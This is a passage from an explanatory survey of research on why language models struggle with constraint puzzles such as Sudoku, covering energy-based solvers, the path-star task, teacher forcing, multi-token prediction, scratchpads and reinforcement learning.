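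*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) lists Sudoku-Extreme scores for general language models tested through the companies' public interfaces. o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 all solved 0.0% of the puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters, solved 55%. Wang and colleagues trained HRM on only 1,000 puzzles, plus variants made by rearranging rows and columns and relabelling digits. HRM repeatedly updates an internal state, a long list of numbers, and then reads every cell of the grid from that state, without writing a scratchpad.

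In *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026), Chen, Gladstone and colleagues added an energy to this kind of network. Their model, EBR, starts from a random internal state. At each step, it moves the state in the direction that lowers the energy fastest and adds a little noise so that different attempts explore different routes. It stops when small changes to the state barely affect the energy. With 1.8 million parameters, EBR solved 99.4% of the puzzles in one attempt and 99.9% when it made five attempts and kept the one with the lowest energy.

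At first sight, this looks like a clear win for revision over left-to-right writing. But the systems differ in much more than that:

| System | How it produces the grid | Sudoku puzzles in training | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1 | left to right, after a scratchpad | no special training | 0.0 |
| Transformer the size of HRM | all cells together, in one pass | 3.8 million | 16.9 |
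| HRM | all cells together, after repeated updates | 1,000 and variants | 55 |
| EBR, energy removed | all cells together, after repeated updates | 1,000 and variants | 60.1 |
| EBR, one attempt | all cells together, after lowering an energy | 1,000 and variants | 99.4 |

The second row shows an ordinary Transformer that Wang and colleagues trained in the same way as HRM. It predicts all the cells together, so it never has to build on an earlier wrong digit, but it failed completely when trained on the 1,000 puzzles and reached only 16.9% with 3.8 million. Making the Transformer deeper helped, while making it wider did not. Wang and colleagues' explanation, which doesn't involve writing order, is that a Transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it answers.

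The fourth row shows that the ability to revise isn't enough either. When Chen and colleagues replaced the energy with an ordinary learned update, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 60.1%. When they kept the energy but removed the part of training that encourages the model to settle only on correct answers, accuracy fell to 45.3%. All three versions could revise every cell. HRM can even fail on a puzzle with a single blank, because it sometimes keeps changing an answer that is already correct.

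Models that can choose their writing order can also fill in parts of an answer too early. *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined 287 Sudokus that its new model solved and a standard masked diffusion model did not. In 45.6% of them, the standard model was too early in filling a cell that required search, while the new model filled that cell later, when fewer digits were possible.

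The zeros need careful interpretation. The three language models date from early 2025, and none had special training on Sudoku, whereas HRM and EBR can do nothing else once trained on it. Wang and colleagues list Claude 3.7 with an "8K context", which may not leave enough room for a search with 22 dead ends. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), a paper on networks similar to HRM, reports that the open next-token model GPT-OSS-20B solved every 4×4 Sudoku and 21.7% of the 9×9 ones without any outside search. Those puzzles may have been easier than Sudoku-Extreme, but the result shows that a fairly small next-token model can solve some full-sized grids.

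### Who is making the claim

Several people who draw the broadest conclusions from Sudoku have a product to promote. Logical Intelligence sells an energy-based model called Kona. In February 2026, it published results from a public demonstration in which Kona solved 96.2% of hard Sudokus, in 313 milliseconds on average. According to the company's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026), the language models solved 2% overall, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%. The company attributes these low scores to "an inherent structural limitation on autoregressive language models" that more computation could not overcome.

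The demonstration doesn't establish that writing left to right caused the failures. Kona had learned Sudoku beforehand, while the language models had no fine-tuning on it. The company switched off code execution, which is reasonable for a test of unaided reasoning. But the language models' attempts also ended after at most about 90 seconds, and the 98% failure rate includes timeouts as well as wrong grids. To isolate the effect of writing order, the company would have had to compare two systems with the same training and the same amount of computation, only one of which wrote from left to right.

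The chief executive of Pathway, another company, makes a similar case in *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs*, an opinion piece in TechRadar. It cites the zero scores as evidence of a structural limit in Transformers and presents Pathway's architecture, BDH, as part of the way forward. The article says that language models cannot reconsider a dead end "without verbalizing every intermediate thought". This implies that they can reconsider one in writing, so the complaint is partly about efficiency.

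The researchers also have commercial ties. Wang and most of the co-authors on the HRM paper work at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. LeCun left Meta, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) gives his current position as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. His argument predates that position. These interests don't make the results wrong, but they are a good reason to separate the measured scores from the explanations that come with them.

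### An energy from the 1980s

A further reply came within weeks of EBR, and from researchers who like energy-based models. In the 1980s, John Hopfield and David Tank designed energies by hand whose lowest points were solutions to certain logic problems. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, made such an energy learnable and called the result CRAM. For a completed grid x, it is a sum of costs:

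E(x) = ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Kᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σᵢ Bᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the digit in cell i. The table Kᵢⱼ gives a penalty for each pair of digits in cells i and j, and Bᵢ gives a penalty for each digit in cell i alone. Training adjusts these penalties so that each digit in a solved grid becomes the most likely one, given the others. Training is fast because it never has to run the search. It took 42 milliseconds on one graphics card, compared with 2.8 hours for EBR.

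Without being given the rules of Sudoku, CRAM learned to penalise equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box. To solve a new puzzle, a program keeps the clues fixed, fills the other cells at random and changes one cell at a time, usually to lower the energy but with some randomness to help it escape local minima. It runs four such searches and stops when one grid has an energy as low as those of the solved training puzzles. CRAM solved 99.996% of Sudoku-Extreme. It matched EBR's best accuracy with less than 1/280 of EBR's computation per puzzle.

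Hoover and colleagues then set the penalties by hand instead of learning them. Using the same penalty for every clash was enough to solve every test puzzle. This energy just counts the clashes in the grid, much as we counted broken clues above. They conclude that a high score on these benchmarks shows only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells, and they warn against using such puzzles to test how well reasoning methods will scale to harder tasks. They say CRAM's basic energy would do poorly on tasks that require first working out quantities that are not visible, such as each cell's distance from the exit of a maze.

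CRAM shows that revising a complete grid is an excellent way to solve Sudoku, which supports the critics on one point. But it also makes Sudoku-Extreme much weaker evidence about reasoning in general. Once the rules are available as a table of penalties, a program can do the rest by trial and error, with a huge number of attempts in a fraction of a second. A language model has to do its trial and error in tokens, and it could fail because searching that way takes too many tokens. EBR's success doesn't show that the same method would work on a roster described in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues also say they have tested EBR only on structured puzzles and don't know whether it will extend to larger models or more general problems.

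### Whether next-token models can look ahead

The view also assumes that a model chooses an early token without taking later ones into account. As the chain rule implies, it doesn't have to. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that the two kinds of model correspond one to one: every energy over whole answers has exactly one matching next-token model, and the reverse. To get the next-token probabilities from an energy E, we add up a weight for every way of finishing the answer:

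p(next token is a) ∝ Σ exp(−E(answer)), summed over all answers that begin with the text so far, followed by a

In the three-slot puzzle, with the number of broken clues as the energy, the right order has weight 1, the four orders that break one clue have weight 0.37 each, and the order that breaks both has weight 0.14. The two orders that start with Ann have a total weight of 1.37, compared with 0.74 for Cal and 0.50 for Ben. Dividing by the overall total gives Ann a 52% probability of coming first, Cal 28% and Ben 19%. Greedy decoding from these probabilities puts Ann first and then Cal, which is the right answer. The probability of each first token already reflects the consequences of choosing it.

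The sum is hard to calculate. Three slots leave only two ways to finish after the first choice, but a Sudoku with 55 blanks leaves 9⁵⁴, more than 10⁵¹. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that autoregressive models replace this intractable sum with a learned approximation. The correspondence Blondel and colleagues proved therefore does not show how well a network of a given size can look ahead. The proofs about next-token generation, discussed later, address what a single pass can compute. LeCun acknowledges in the interview that next-token training indirectly gives good whole sequences a high probability, but finds it "not obvious" why this works.

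There is direct evidence that at least one model looks ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it wrote rhyming couplets. They found that before the model began the second line, this activity already represented words the line might end on, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word instead. The planned word therefore influenced the words before it.

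This contradicts LeCun's statement in the interview that language models produce one token after another "without planning the answer". But a couplet requires only modest planning. The model has to keep track of one target word for a single line, and many different lines can lead to it. In a Sudoku or a roster, an early entry has to be compatible with dozens of later ones that the model hasn't yet determined, and finding a compatible set may take many failed attempts.

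## The view that next-token training causes the failures

A model that can plan a rhyme may be unable to plan a roster because it never learned in training to look that far ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan think LeCun's compounding-error argument overlooks this possibility because it assumes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor, which then makes occasional errors as it writes. They argue that on some problems, training doesn't produce an accurate predictor.

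They blame teacher forcing. For a prompt and a correct answer r₁, …, rₙ, training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Training is fast because the earlier tokens always come from the correct answer, so the network can predict every position in one pass. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, call this method, teacher forcing, the "implicit standard" for Transformer language models.

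But the correct earlier tokens can reveal the later ones. The answer to the three-slot puzzle is Ann, Cal, Ben. During training, the model predicts the third name with Ann and Cal already in its input, so it only has to pick the remaining name. It can get that token right on every training puzzle without using the clues.

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task that shows this problem in its simplest form. The task uses a path-star graph, which has a centre with d arms of equal length. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives the centre and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

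Suppose the prompt lists the connections 9→22, 12→7, 30→5, 12→41, 7→30 and 41→9, with 12 as the centre and 22 as the goal. The correct path is 12, 41, 9, 22. Once 41 is in place, the model can find 9 without using the goal, by looking up the only connection that starts at 41. It can then find 22 in the same way. But to choose between 7 and 41, the model first has to trace back from 22 to 9 and from 9 to 41.

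During training the model always sees the correct previous node, so it can predict every node after the first step with the simple lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more about finding the goal from the later nodes and can learn to look ahead only from the first step.

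That one token gives the network little guidance in learning how to trace back. Suppose tracing back takes four lookups, and the network could use any of ten operations for each. Only one of the 10,000 combinations gives the right first step, and getting three of the four right is no better than getting none. Under assumptions like these, the search for the right procedure grows exponentially with the length of the arm.

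In one experiment, the graphs had five arms of five nodes each, counting the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples and tested them on new graphs of the same size. The models were GPT-Mini, a small Transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, a pretrained Transformer; and Mamba, which is not a Transformer. Guessing an arm at random would be correct 20% of the time.

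| What the model learns to predict | GPT-Mini (%) | GPT-2 Large (%) | Mamba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| path from centre to goal, teacher forcing | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| path from goal to centre, teacher forcing | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| path from centre to goal, correct earlier nodes hidden | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| first step only | not tested | 18.9 | not tested |

The first row matches random guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first step, all three models followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When they supplied the correct first step, GPT-Mini made few mistakes even on paths 40 nodes long. So nearly all the errors occurred at the first step, rather than building up along the path as LeCun's formula would suggest.

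Reversing the path makes every step a lookup, because only one connection leads into each node. The success in the second row shows that the networks can do these lookups and can learn them from 200,000 examples. It doesn't show whether the failures come from next-token training or from writing the answer left to right, since the reversed task would be easier under either explanation.

The third row separates them better. In that row, a dummy token replaced the correct earlier nodes, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. The model predicts the first step from the prompt alone in both the first and third rows, yet GPT-2 Large went from guessing that step in the first row to almost always getting it right in the third. This "teacherless" training is hard, though. Mamba never learned the task this way, GPT-Mini learned it only on graphs with two arms of five nodes, and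 GPT-2 Large failed when there were 20 arms or when the arms had 20 nodes.

The cheat does damage because the model loses the help that the other nodes could have given it in learning the first step. The last row rules out active interference from the cheat, since GPT-2 Large still guessed when the rest of the path was removed and there was nothing to cheat on.

### Left-to-right writers with different training

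If next-token training causes the failures, a model that still writes from left to right should succeed once it is trained differently. This would not follow if the writing order were the cause. The teacherless models are not quite a fair test of this prediction, because they produced the whole path at once instead of writing it node by node.

Multi-token prediction gives a cleaner test. From each position t, the model predicts the next k tokens, using a separate output layer for each:

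loss = −Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), with m running from 1 to k

With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token training. With k = 2, the model also has to predict a token without seeing the one directly before it, so a single lookup is no longer enough.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several tokens at once but used only the first output layer at test time, so the models still wrote one token at a time. On path-star graphs with two arms of five nodes, models trained only on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they received. Training models to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

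They also tested 3-SAT, a standard constraint satisfaction problem in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the models learned to predict seven tokens ahead. That is a large improvement on a problem with global constraints, with no change in writing order. On Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the task. (Experiments on Sudokus and zebra puzzles, discussed later, make a similar comparison.)

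Huang and colleagues proved how the extra prediction helps a simplified two-layer network on the smallest path-star graph. It trains the first layer directly to find the goal, so the second layer only has to look up the node before it. Next-token training gives the first layer no separate signal, so the network has to learn both steps together.

Another change to training also works. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) adds a second network that reads the end of the text backwards, and trains the pair to predict the previous token as well as the next one. At test time the model needs only the forward network and generates text as usual. It solved path-star graphs of all three sizes tested, including two on which teacherless training failed.

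Hu and colleagues also proved that once a model has perfected the cheat, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning parity, which is deciding whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any entry reverses the answer, so a network that has learned part of the rule gets no sign of progress. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports better lookahead from training a model to predict its own next internal state, again without changing how it generates text.

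### Tasks that no writing order makes easy

The path-star task becomes easy in reverse, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that models may just need to write in the right order. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed four open-ended tasks, three of which have no helpful order. One requires a list of connections that can be rearranged into a single circle, such as "B–C, A–B, C–A". No connection naturally comes first, and whether the list forms a circle depends on all of them. Another task requires lists that form a line, and a third requires triangles from a network of connections that the model has memorised.

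The fourth task does have a better order, and it shows how teacher forcing can waste data. The model learns a set of parents and their children, then has to write two siblings followed by their parent. The easiest method is to choose the parent first, much as the writer of a pun starts from the punchline. But under teacher forcing, the model sees both siblings before it predicts the parent, so it never has to choose the parent in advance. It then has to learn the sibling pairs one by one. With 100 parents and ten children each, there are roughly 10,000 sibling pairs to learn, compared with 1,000 parent–child links.

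Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Adding teacherless training to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model raised this share nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks, although the model still wrote from left to right. The gains were much smaller or absent for an 86-million-parameter Transformer. A diffusion model of similar size scored up to five times as high as that Transformer did with next-token training. The diffusion model differs from the Transformer in both training and writing order, so the Gemma result is better evidence about training alone.

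The failure here is also milder than on the path-star task. Next-token training produced some valid new answers, and the researchers expect its disadvantage to shrink with more data. They did not test reinforcement learning or written reasoning.

### Whether the shortcut is really to blame

Later work has cast doubt on the Clever Hans explanation. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the original failure, then changed the prompt. When each arm's connections were listed together and in order, and the question came before the graph, ordinary teacher forcing succeeded in every trial with two to five arms. Part of the difficulty is therefore piecing together the shuffled arms.

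In a follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found several other ways to make the shuffled task learnable with teacher forcing. Hiding some of the correct earlier nodes helped, as Bachmann and Nagarajan would expect. But so did mixing arms of different lengths, or choosing the target from anywhere along an arm instead of always from its end. The last two changes leave the cheat fully available. They help because some training problems now need only a short trace back, and the model can build on these to learn longer ones. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is hard because it contains no easier versions of itself.

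Huang and colleagues reached a compatible result with trees that branch at every node, where looking up the previous node never determines the next step. Removing this cheat helped next-token training, which then improved with more data or a larger model, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

The mix of training problems also matters on more general graphs. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that a Transformer learned to search almost perfectly when its training graphs were spread evenly over lookaheads of up to 12 steps. The model also handled lookaheads of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

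These findings refute the claim that teacher forcing cannot teach a model to look ahead. They still point to training as the cause of the failures, because every successful model wrote from left to right. Sudokus and rosters come in easier versions, with fewer blanks or fewer nurses, so the path-star task may be an unusually harsh case. But all of Frydenlund's remedies stopped working as the graphs grew, even though the largest had only five arms or 15 nodes per arm.

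### Larger models

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test large models. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, did, using path-star graphs and asking only for the first step. They trained each model on a single arm length, so it could not build up from easier problems, and allowed no written reasoning. The table gives the longest arm, in steps from the centre to the goal, on which a model did clearly better than chance:

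| Model | How it learned the task | Longest arm |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | examples in the prompt | 7 |

The arms in the earlier experiment were four steps long by this count, so scale does overcome the original failure. But an enormous increase in size lets models handle very few additional steps. Larger models improved more at handling many arms than at handling long ones.

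The number of layers doesn't seem to explain the limit. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a Transformer with k layers can look ahead 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps, which is 33 steps for the eight layers of the smallest model. The proof assumes no causal mask, so it does not apply exactly to these models. Xu and colleagues found that some models that had learned shorter arms beat chance on arms of up to eight steps, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps taught them nothing. These models could therefore carry out a longer search than they could learn from the final answer alone.

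Studies of ordinary text also find limited planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, examined Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models that planned could represent a coming word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a" before it. This ability grew with size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. *What's the plan?* (2026) found evidence of planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. Next-token training evidently teaches some lookahead, though perhaps not enough for a problem in which dozens of entries depend on one another.

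### After reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs and rewards a correct final answer, so the model is no longer given the correct earlier tokens, but this does not guarantee that it will learn to plan. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a very simple Transformer on a graph task that it could solve only by writing out the intermediate steps. They proved that rewarding the final answer is enough to teach it to follow the graph node by node, if enough training problems need only a few steps. Without those easy problems, learning becomes infeasible, much as Frydenlund found with teacher forcing.

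*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a model trained on parity problems with both short answers and long, worked ones. Each round of rewarding correct answers works like more next-token training on a mixture with a larger share of worked answers. In both analyses, reinforcement learning helps by getting the model to write out its reasoning. Neither analysis shows that it fixes the model's weakness at answering directly, and GPT-5.4's limit of seven steps with reasoning off suggests that this weakness persists in recent models.

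The limit largely disappears when models can write out the search. Xu and colleagues trained models to trace the path back from the goal in a scratchpad before naming the first step, and the models solved graphs with arms of 20 steps after only 20 training updates. The scratchpad holds the same reversed path that Bachmann and Nagarajan used, but the model writes it before the answer instead of in place of it. The models still learned by next-token prediction and wrote from left to right.

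Training on worked solutions also greatly improved results on school mathematics problems in experiments by Fahes and colleagues. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 14.0% of the problems after teacher forcing on answers alone and 44.7% after teacher forcing on worked solutions. Blending each model's own predictions into the correct earlier tokens added only another 2.1 to 4.1 points across seven models.

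## The view that the models lack written-out working

A third explanation, suggested by the success of scratchpads on the path-star task, is that the models fail on global constraints because they have to answer before they can write out their working.

The argument starts from the fixed amount of computation that a Transformer does for each token. Suppose the first cell of a Sudoku depends on a chain of forty deductions, each of which needs the one before. A network with eight layers may well be unable to complete that chain in one pass, however well it is trained. With a scratchpad, each pass takes in everything written so far and can build on earlier results, so a thousand tokens of working give the model a thousand sequential passes.

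### A search written out as text

In the three-slot puzzle, Ann is not last and Ben comes directly after Cal. A model that starts with the wrong guess could write:

1. Try Cal in the first slot.
2. Ben comes directly after Cal, so Ben is second.
3. Only Ann is left, so Ann is third.
4. Ann cannot be last. Dead end, so Cal is not first.
5. Go back and try Ann in the first slot.
6. Ben comes directly after Cal, so Cal is second and Ben is third.
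7. Both clues hold. The answer is Ann, Cal, Ben.

Each line is one small step from the clues and the lines above it. The answer doesn't begin until line 7, so "Try Cal" doesn't commit the model to a final answer, and the bad guess adds only a few extra lines. But the model must notice the contradiction in line 4, or it will copy a wrong order into its answer.

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) measured how much written-out working helps on small 3-SAT problems in *PENCIL*. They trained a six-layer Transformer to decide whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. One version answered directly, while the other first wrote out a search that tried each variable as true and as false and backtracked from dead ends. Half the formulas had a solution, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

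| Variables in the formula | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, correct (%) | 66 | 57 | 46 | 51 | 46 | 51 | 49 | 51 |
| Scratchpad, correct (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 84 | 63 | 54 | 50 |

With five variables there are only 32 possible assignments, yet the direct version did no better than guessing, while the version with a scratchpad made no mistakes on 100 test problems. The direct version may have had enough computation but never learned how to use it, since a network could perhaps check all 32 assignments in parallel in one pass. A scratchpad provides more computation, and its worked examples also teach the model a method step by step. The scratchpad version did worse beyond six variables because its working no longer fitted into the text the model could read.

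### Filling in the easy cells first

Written-out working can be part of the answer. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024), Shah, Dikkala and colleagues trained an ordinary next-token Transformer with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million solved Sudokus. The model wrote each cell as three tokens giving its row, column and digit, so it could fill the cells in any order while still writing the text from left to right.

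Shah and colleagues changed only the order of the cells in the training solutions. One order ran row by row from the top left, and another was random. The third came from a solver that used seven strategies popular with human players and tried the easier ones first, so it listed the cells roughly in the order a person could work them out.

| Order of cells in training | Correct cells (%) | Completely solved puzzles (%) |
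|---|---|---|
| random | about 52 | about 1 |
| row by row | 58.6 | 7.2 |
| solver's order | 94.2 | 87.2 |
| solver's order, with beam search keeping five candidates | 98.0 | 94.2 |

Each cell filled in the solver's order is a step of working that makes the next cell easier to fill. A model that works row by row often has to fill a cell before it has the digits that would determine it.

The order matters during training as well as during writing. When the researchers told the model trained on cells in random order which cell the solver would fill next at each step, its accuracy per cell rose by only about three points, to 54.6%. They suspect that the model spent so much of its training on cells it could not yet work out that it learned even the easy strategies badly. The same hints raised the accuracy of the model trained in the solver's order from 94.2% to 99.0%, so most of its remaining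 mistakes came from choosing the wrong cell to fill, rather than the wrong digit for a suitable cell.

The model also did a fair amount of reasoning that it never wrote down. Five of the seven strategies rule digits out instead of placing one in a cell, and the training solutions did not show those steps. To see whether the model kept track of them, Shah and colleagues gave it a partly filled grid and the position of an empty cell. They then compared the digits the solver still allowed there with the same number of the model's most probable digits. The two sets overlapped by 93% on average when 35 cells were full and by 99% when 75 were. This is suggestive, but the test covered only puzzles that the model went on to solve. A model could also get much of the overlap just by excluding the digits already in the same row, column or box.

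The result was similar for Zebra puzzles, a type of logic grid, but the gap between the fixed order and the solver's order was smaller. The model solved almost none of them when trained in random order, 79.4% when trained in a fixed order and 91.2% when trained in the solver's order. Beam search raised the last figure to 92.0%. The researchers think the model did fairly well with the fixed order because many of the test puzzles were small.

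Every puzzle in these experiments can be solved by step-by-step deduction. Shah and colleagues discarded more than a third of the original three million Sudokus because their solver could not finish them without guessing. The training data contained no wrong guesses or dead ends, so the results don't show that the model could recover from one.

### Learning to guess and go back

A model that can write at length may still search badly. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, gave random Sudokus to several general language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. None produced a correct grid, although DeepSeek-R1 took more than eight minutes per puzzle. The researchers report that the models could not backtrack after a wrong inference and often ended with a contradictory grid. These were early-2025 models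 without special training on Sudoku.

Giannoulis and colleagues then taught backtracking to a network identical to the one in the previous experiment. A program wrote the training transcripts, which follow these steps:

1. Fill every cell that the basic rules of Sudoku determine.
2. If cells remain, write a token for "no more forced moves", then a number for how many guesses are now active.
3. Guess a digit for one cell and apply the rules again.
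4. If the grid becomes contradictory, write a token for "dead end", return to the last guess and try another digit in the same cell.
5. Write an end token when the grid is complete.

The final answer is the last digit the model wrote for each cell. Earlier digits stay in the transcript but do not affect the answer.

They also changed the loss. When the rules determine five cells at once, any of the five is a good next move, but the ordinary loss rewards only the one that happens to come next in the transcript. Giannoulis and colleagues instead used

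loss = −Σ log pᵢ, summed over every valid next move i

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to move i. This made learning much faster, though the ordinary loss eventually reached high accuracy on the rule-following part too.

The model solved 98.9% of 100,000 random Sudokus, including those that require guessing. On the easier set that Shah and colleagues had selected, it solved 99.5%, compared with 87.2% for their model without beam search. On the full collection that set came from, it solved 98.9% and their model solved 67.2%. The two models had the same network and both wrote one token at a time. They differed in their training puzzles, loss and way of encoding moves, so backtracking alone does not explain the improvement. But the gap is larger on the full collection, which includes puzzles the earlier model had no method for. The same approach solved 99% of problems in a version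 of SAT in which exactly one condition in each clause must be true.

A simpler method did even better, solving 99.8% of random Sudokus. The model fills the forced cells, makes one guess and applies the rules again. If that doesn't complete the grid, it starts over with no memory of the failed attempt. This works because almost all random Sudokus contain at least one cell whose correct digit makes the rest follow from the basic rules. The researchers call such a guess a backdoor.

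The loss for this version measures the expected number of attempts the model needs. If the model samples a guess each time, and the backdoors together have probability P, this number is 1/P. Suppose there are two backdoors. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01 needs 1.1 attempts on average, while one that gives each 0.25 needs two. The earlier loss, which adds up the negative logarithms, is lower for the second model (2.8 against 4.7) because it heavily penalises the low probability the first gives to one backdoor, even though the solver needs only one of them. Training on the expected number of attempts gave a median of 1.5 guesses per puzzle, compared with 2.2 for the earlier loss. Filling in correct digits at random, without knowing which were backdoors, would have taken 2.3.

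These results support the view that the models lack written-out working, although random Sudokus need very little search. The puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme need far more search, so one guess would often not be enough. Giannoulis and colleagues acknowledge that their full backtracking method quickly becomes impractical for anything beyond small problems.

### Rewarding correct answers

In both Sudoku experiments, the model learned from transcripts produced by a program that could already solve the puzzles. No such transcripts exist for most problems stated in ordinary language. *Show Your Work* (2021), the paper that introduced scratchpads, suggested reinforcement learning as the next step, so that models could learn to use a scratchpad without worked examples.

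*Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to 36 kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, zebra puzzles and Minesweeper. A program checks each answer, and for 30 of the kinds another program can generate new puzzles at a chosen difficulty. The researchers, mainly at ByteDance, started with the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B. They first trained it on correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, along with an equal number of mathematics problems. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each answer that passed the check.

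| Stage | Enigmata puzzles (%) | Puzzles from another benchmark, KOR-Bench (%) | AIME 2024 mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 12.6 | 54.7 | 16.6 |
| after copying worked solutions | 46.6 | 61.0 | 62.0 |
| after reinforcement learning | 62.6 | 65.0 | 60.6 |

The final model beat OpenAI's o1, which scored 54.9% on the Enigmata puzzles. About two thirds of its improvement came from copying DeepSeek-R1's working before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised the score on logic puzzles from 71.6% to 90.2% and on search puzzles from 39.3% to 70.4%, but did not improve the score on graph puzzles. Its success also depended on the earlier copying stage. On Light Up, a hard puzzle about placing lamps in a grid, reinforcement learning on a mixture of all the puzzles failed unless the model had already seen worked solutions to that puzzle.

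The skill transferred to other puzzles, but only weakly to other subjects. KOR-Bench scores rose at both stages, while the large gain in mathematics came entirely from the first stage, which included mathematics problems. The researchers also added 20,000 puzzles to the reinforcement learning of a much larger model, Seed1.5-Thinking, which has 200 billion parameters and uses 20 billion for each token. Its scores on four mathematics and science tests rose by 0.4 to 1.9 points. The largest gain, on AIME 2025, amounts to about half a problem out of 30.

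Answers tended to get longer as rewards rose, which fits the view that the model was learning to use more working. But on ARC-AGI 1, a set of visual puzzles, the model's correct answers had shorter reasoning than its wrong ones, perhaps because it wrote more when it was stuck. *SynLogic* (Liu et al.) reports broader transfer from a similar collection of logic tasks, which made training in mathematics and coding more efficient when they were mixed in.

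The Enigmata scores are somewhat unreliable. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the checkers for Light Up and a navigation task accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid, and that the crosswords contained made-up letters. These flaws probably do not explain most of the remaining failures. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) tested newer models on 1,901 Enigmata puzzles, only 120 of which were of those three kinds. With reasoning effort set to high, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 72.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 70.9%.

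### A transcript that only grows

The main objection to this view is that a scratchpad is a poor place to keep track of a search. After line 5 of the three-slot trace, the text contains both "Cal in the first slot" and "Ann in the first slot", and the model has to work out that line 4 cancelled Cal's placement. That is easy with seven lines, but after twenty dead ends in a Sudoku, the text may contain hundreds of cancelled digits, and no line shows the current grid. The model must reconstruct it from the whole history before each move.

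*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that scratchpads become difficult to use reliably over long sequences and do not check that each step follows from the last. Jeon and colleagues contrast a transcript with a "revisable canvas", where the model always works on the current state of the answer. Written-out working also has a hard length limit, because a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. *Show Your Work* used only problems whose working fitted into 512 tokens.

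The restarting Sudoku model avoids a long history by forgetting each failed attempt, but that suits problems in which one good guess is enough. Yang and colleagues proposed a more general remedy, which is to erase working once it has served its purpose. Their model, PENCIL, learns to write three special markers. One opens a piece of working, the next separates the working from its result, and the last closes the piece. When the closing marker appears, a simple program deletes the markers and the working and keeps the result:

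earlier text + working + result → earlier text + result

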